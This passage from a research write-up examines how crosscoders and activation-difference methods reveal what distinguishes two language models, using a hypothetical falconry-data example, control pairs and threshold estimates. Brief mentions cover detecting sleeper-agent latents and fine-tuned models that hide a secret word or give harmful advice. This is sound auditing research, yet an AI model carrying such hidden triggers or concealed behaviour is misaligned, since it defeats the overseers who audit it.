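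Testing latents by steering can also discard real differences. Qwen's exclusive latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 were easy to interpret but had no consistent effect when amplified. They may be false alarms or represent something Qwen treats differently only in particular contexts.

Delta-Crosscoder requires far less checking, with three candidates per model, and usually only the top one caused the behaviour. Its published false-positive rate of zero counts fine-tuned models for which the method found nothing useful, so it does not measure false alarms. Better evidence comes from a test on two identical copies of Llama, where every latent in the larger section had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, almost exactly balanced. This test is easy to pass because identical models have zero difference on every token. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned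 on the same harmless text in a different order. They would differ slightly everywhere, so the test would show whether the method mistakes such noise for a change in behaviour.

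## How small a difference in training data can these methods reveal?

No one appears to have measured how small a difference in pretraining data these methods can reveal. A rough estimate from SAE results is that a crosscoder with about 131,000 latents would usually miss a concept that only one model has learned, unless the concept occurs at least once in every 65,000 to 131,000 tokens of the text used to compare the models. Researchers can make a rare concept that common by adding text about it, but they first have to guess what the concept is about.

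Suppose two models, A and B, have the same design and the same training text, except that the developers removed everything about falconry from B's. Falconry makes up 0.01% of A's text, or one token in 10,000. The concept of a trained hawk comes up about once in 100 tokens of falconry text, so it occurs once in a million tokens of A's text overall. A crosscoder can reveal this concept as a difference only if four conditions hold:

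1. A learned the concept from the falconry text, and B did not learn it elsewhere.
2. The comparison text makes A use the concept.
3. The crosscoder has a latent free to represent it.
4. Researchers correctly label that latent as exclusive to A.

If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

### What the model learned, and what triggers it

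In a pretraining run of 300 billion tokens, the concept of a trained hawk would appear about 300,000 times in A's data. A would almost certainly learn something from these examples, but not necessarily something that B lacks. B's data still includes text about hawks and about animal training, and B may represent a trained hawk as a combination of the two.

Asking the models about falconry is an imperfect check, because a model's answers can understate what its activations contain. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the output matrix, which turns the last activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. After 1,000 training steps, the small model Pythia-1B preferred "is" to "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the output matrix from the end of training to the same activation vector, the preference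 switched to "are". This gap occurred early in training, although the paper cites related gaps in fully trained models. A better check would be to train linear classifiers to detect falconry concepts in each model's activations.

The comparison text matters because an ordinary crosscoder learns only from the activations the text produces. If nothing in the text concerns falconry, the two models may behave identically on all of it. He et al. avoided this problem by training crosscoders on weights instead of activations. The output matrix has one row of weights per vocabulary token, and each crosscoder reconstructs every row at 32 points in training. A rare token's row counts as much as the row for "the", and no one has to choose a text. The crosscoders explained 81 to 92% of the variance in the rows and had no dead latents.

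The same approach might work for comparing A and B, but so far it has been used only on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a training run. It also covers only one matrix, where knowledge of falconry would show up only if it changed how the model scores particular tokens. Most knowledge of a subject probably lies in other weights.

### An estimate from the frequency rule

No one has tested the frequency rule on crosscoders, so this estimate is inferred from SAE results. Suppose a crosscoder has 131,072 alive latents and trains on 100 million tokens, roughly the scale that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Under the Sonnet rule, a concept has about even odds of getting a latent if it occurs once in 131,000 tokens, or 763 times in the training text. The trained hawk occurs once in a million tokens, or 100 times, so it is nearly eight times too rare for even odds.

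An exclusive latent reduces the reconstruction error in only one model, so the concept probably has to occur about twice as often, or once in 65,500 tokens. It would have to occur even more often if A represents it weakly.

A larger dictionary would help more than training on more text of the same kind, which would provide more examples of the concept without making it more frequent relative to competing concepts. By the same reasoning, about 2 million alive latents would give an exclusive one-in-a-million concept a 50% chance of being recovered.

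Many of those latents might be unreliable, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, on Google's Gemma 3 4B. Of the million latents in the largest one, only about 22,000 reappeared when training started from a different random seed. The number that reappeared grew more slowly than the dictionary. If crosscoders behave similarly, a falconry latent might appear in one run but not in the next.

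The estimate is less discouraging for falconry as a whole, because a latent that fired on every token of falconry text would fire once in 10,000 tokens, often enough to pass the threshold. A crosscoder could then detect the subject while missing nearly all the concepts within it. However, this applies the rule to a whole subject, and the evidence for the rule came from names of things. The latent could also be shared, because B can recognise that a passage is about birds and hunting.

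### Adding text about the suspected subject

Researchers who suspect that the training data differ in falconry content can add falconry text to the comparison. The table is based on an assumed total of 100 million tokens, with the trained hawk still occurring once per 100 tokens of falconry text.

| Falconry's share of the comparison text | Concept frequency | Occurrences | Frequency relative to the exclusive threshold |
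|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as in A's training text | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 66 |

The concept reaches the threshold when falconry makes up about 0.15% of the text, or 150,000 tokens. That is about the length of a long novel, so a known subject requires little text.

It is hard to know which subjects to add to the text. A researcher who already suspects that the models differ on falconry can ask both about it, which takes much less work than training a crosscoder. A crosscoder would still be useful if A's answers hide its knowledge of falconry, or for finding which falconry concepts differ. Researchers without a particular suspicion could include many subjects, but at 0.15% each, about 650 would fill the text. Letting each model write part of the text, as Kassem and colleagues did,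 avoids guessing only if A mentions falconry when answering ordinary prompts.

Added text can also produce latents that only reflect its words. A crosscoder reduces this risk somewhat because both models process the same words, so such a latent should be classified as shared.

Researchers can separate the two effects more directly in fine-tuned models. Stage-wise diffing, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, further trains an existing dictionary on either the new text or the new model's activations. Latents that change only when the model changes are better evidence of something the model learned. The method has isolated latents related to the trained behaviour in two kinds of sleeper agent. It requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, so it would not work for A and B if they were trained separately.

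### False exclusive latents as a noise floor

Even if the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent for trained hawks, researchers still have to find it among latents that look exclusive for other reasons. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, about two-thirds of the latents identified as chat-only with an L1 penalty were not truly chat-only. BatchTopK produces far fewer of these false latents, but a crosscoder that reserves latents for each model will have exclusive ones even if both models were trained on the same text.

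Counting exclusive latents is a poor way to detect a small difference. Suppose models trained on identical text typically yield 134 latents exclusive to one of them. If that number varied like a count of independent random events, its standard deviation would be about 12, and five extra latents for falconry would go unnoticed. Researchers would have to identify the falconry latents by the text that activates them.

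In the example, A saw everything that B saw, so text missing from A's training data cannot directly explain the latents exclusive to B. Their number gives a rough estimate of how many of A's exclusive latents would have appeared even without the difference in training data.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared models resembling a small Claude 3 Sonnet and consistently found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. The interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Removing chat transcripts from the comparison text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but they remained just as evenly split between the two models. In the artificial data, however, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions.

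They suggest that both models may have the same concepts but use them in slightly different contexts. When they simulated concepts that rarely fired in both models at once, the crosscoder represented them as two equal sets of exclusive latents. If most of the exclusive latents for A and B arose this way, a few for falconry would hardly change their relative numbers.

### Why a control pair is needed

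To measure the noise, researchers need to run the same comparison on two models trained on the same text with different seeds. Any latent that appears exclusive to one of these models must come from chance differences in training or from the crosscoder itself.

Comparing a model with an identical copy is too easy a test. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. They also ran two controls using only the original model. None of 12 crosscoders produced an exclusive latent when both sides received identical activations. When the two sides received activations from separate halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many exclusive latents as in the real comparison.

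Those false latents reappeared across crosscoder seeds about as consistently as the latents in the real comparison. Retraining a crosscoder with different seeds can therefore show whether a latent is a fluke of one run, but not whether it reflects a difference in what the models learned. Fujisawa and Kondo also removed the exclusive latents found in the real comparison and detected no effect on the mathematics task beyond that of removing random latents of matched size. The test used only 100 problems, so it could have missed a small effect.

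Neither control involved two separately trained models, which can differ greatly internally. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small networks trained from different seeds. At late points in the networks, at least 98% of SAE latents had a counterpart in another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But predictions about the function of individual components transferred poorly between seeds, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. The paper attributes the mismatch to a rotation of the networks' internal coordinates. A crosscoder can allow for a rotation because each latent has a separate direction in each model, but other differences between seeds could still produce exclusive latents.

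Researchers have begun to apply this kind of control to fine-tuning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures the changes from supervised fine-tuning (training a model on example responses) relative to the variation between training runs.

For the falconry example, researchers could reasonably train three models with the falconry text and three without it. This gives nine pairs in which only one model saw the text, and six control pairs in which both or neither did. A latent for trained hawks that appeared in most of the nine and none of the six would be strong evidence that the text caused the difference. Each comparison should also use several crosscoder seeds, since even SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds share only some of their latents. The main obstacle is cost, because researchers can train six small models, but nobody outside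 a large developer can retrain a commercial one to obtain a control.

### Crosscoders trained across checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids this expense, because several developers of open models publish their checkpoints. A later checkpoint's training data includes everything in an earlier one's, plus more text. Crosscoders can then show which concepts the model gained between the two checkpoints.

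Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 800 million tokens to train each crosscoder, and up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model. Some latents represented directions that already existed in the random starting weights. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the model had trained on about 2 billion of its nearly 300 billion tokens. Latents that responded to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most of those that responded to repeated sequences appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

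These crosscoders provide some evidence that the length of a latent's direction indicates whether a model has a concept. Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations when a latent would fire. The classifiers' errors fell as the latent's direction grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. Ge and colleagues trained the crosscoders with a penalty that levels off for strong activations, so the result may not extend to crosscoders with an L1 penalty.

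The experiments do not show how much text a model needs to learn a concept. If a concept occurs once per million tokens, Pythia would have trained on about 2,000 examples of it by step 1,000 and about 286,000 by the end of training, but it would also have trained on more of everything else. Ge and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 between how complex a latent seemed and how late it peaked, but they did not compare when latents peaked with how often their concepts occurred. A latent could peak late because its concept is rare or because it is complex.

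*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time from three models with about a billion parameters each. Its crosscoders had 16,384 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens sampled from each model's own training data or a close substitute. More latents were dead when the checkpoints were further apart in training. A crosscoder for two very different models may therefore have fewer live latents than its size suggests, which would raise the threshold in the falconry estimate.

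Instead of relying on the lengths of directions, Bayazit and colleagues measured how much each latent helped the model choose a correct verb form. If switching off a latent changes the model's preference by $e_1$ at one checkpoint and $e_2$ at another, its score for the second checkpoint is

$$\frac{|e_2|}{|e_1|+|e_2|}$$

A latent with effects of 0.1 and 0.3 at two checkpoints would score 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. With three checkpoints, each score is one effect divided by the sum of all three. This score identified more relevant latents than the relative decoder norm did, but it requires a task on which to measure the effects. For falconry, researchers would need questions about falconry, so they would again have to guess the subject.

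An exclusive latent does not necessarily mean that the other model's training data lacked some text. In a comparison of Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a latent for compound nouns in scientific writing affected verb choice almost exclusively at 4 billion. The final model had read all the text that the 4-billion-token model had, so a lack of text cannot explain why the latent had little effect in the final model. Anthropic similarly notes that, in its comparisons of models from different developers, an exclusive latent could result from a deliberate training decision or arise indirectly from the data.

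### Comparing activations without a dictionary

Some differences are so widespread that researchers can find them without training a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning.
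2. At each of the first five token positions, subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the samples.
3. Translate each average difference into the vocabulary tokens it most resembles.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, and read the answers.

For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", and the model answered a request for a joke with something like a baking manual. Across different kinds of fine-tuned models, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training subject.

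The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The agent had to work out what each of the 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word and one preferred cats.

| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Broad purpose identified | Score of at least 4 out of 5 |
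|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompts and answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method finds the subject of the training data much more reliably than the details, since a score of 4 usually required specific facts. Kassem and colleagues report that their Delta-Crosscoder matches this method on ten fine-tuned models of the same kinds, without needing an agent to question the models. A dictionary is therefore not essential for studying narrow fine-tuning.

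Subtracting activations makes sense only if both models use the same internal coordinates. Fine-tuning usually changes these coordinates only slightly, but there is no reason to expect models trained from different seeds to share them. If A and B began from different weights, the average difference between their activations would mostly reflect their different coordinates.

### Why concentrated text leaves a clearer trace

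Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training sample is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's. The loss rose on the fine-tuning text, so the shift had been lowering it there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift is overfitting. In a Gemma model it rose slightly, but about as much as it did when they replaced the activation along unrelated directions.

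A simple calculation shows why scattering the text weakens this shift. Suppose a constant shift of size $b$ gives a loss of $(1-b)^2$ on text about the subject and $b^2$ on all other text. If the subject makes up a share $p$ of the training text, the average loss is

$$p(1-b)^2+(1-p)b^2$$

This is lowest when $b=p$, so the best constant shift is 1 if all the text is about the subject, 0.5 if half of it is, and 0.0001 for falconry in A's pretraining text. Model A does better by representing falconry only when it comes up. Comparing its activations on unrelated text would then reveal almost nothing.

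Minder and colleagues diluted 40,000 fine-tuning samples about a false fact with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Adding 4,000 made the traces much weaker, and in Llama 3.2 1B they fell to the level of the original model. The simple calculation would predict a drop of only 9%, so real models evidently learn to confine the subject to relevant text more readily than the calculation implies. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, no agent averaged above 2, the score for identifying the broad subject. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact text, the answers produced by steering were close to normal in all three models tested.

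The amount of text about the false fact stayed constant in this experiment, so its share of the mixture matters as well as its quantity. Part of the decline occurred because the models also learned the false facts less well as ordinary text was added. This effect was largest in Llama and much smaller in the other two models.

A share of 50% is 5,000 times the share of falconry in A's training text. Crosscoders should be able to find more diluted subjects than the Activation Difference Lens can, because they can use text that triggers the concept. Crosscoders have succeeded on narrowly fine-tuned models, but nobody varied the share of distinguishing text in those tests, so the results are little help in estimating how much more diluted a subject could be.

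Fine-tuning may also be easier to detect because it comes last. When Minder and colleagues compared a fine-tuned chat model with its base version, their agent identified the false facts about as well as before, despite the other differences between the two models. Chat training on its own left little or no trace, and training on a broader specialist domain left a partial one. In pretraining, A's last falconry passage would be mixed in with millions of others, with no final stage devoted to falconry.

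### Measuring the threshold

The mixing experiment is the only one we found that varies the share of distinguishing text, and it covers only fine-tuning. A similar measurement for pretraining seems feasible with small models. Researchers could invent 40 subjects, so that B could not learn about them elsewhere, and add them to A's training text in four groups of ten. Each subject would make up 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the text, depending on its group, and all 40 would make up about 1.1%. B would get ordinary text in their place.

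One pair of models would then test four shares at once, and control pairs would show how often a crosscoder flags a subject by chance. Linear classifiers trained on A's activations would show which subjects A had learned. Researchers could run each crosscoder first on text that mentions the subjects as rarely as A's training text did, and then on text that mentions them all equally often. If subjects were flagged only on the second text, their rarity in the first would explain why they were missed there. If A had learned a subject but no crosscoder flagged it on either text, the likelier causes would be competition from shared concepts, a weak representation in A, or a wrong label.
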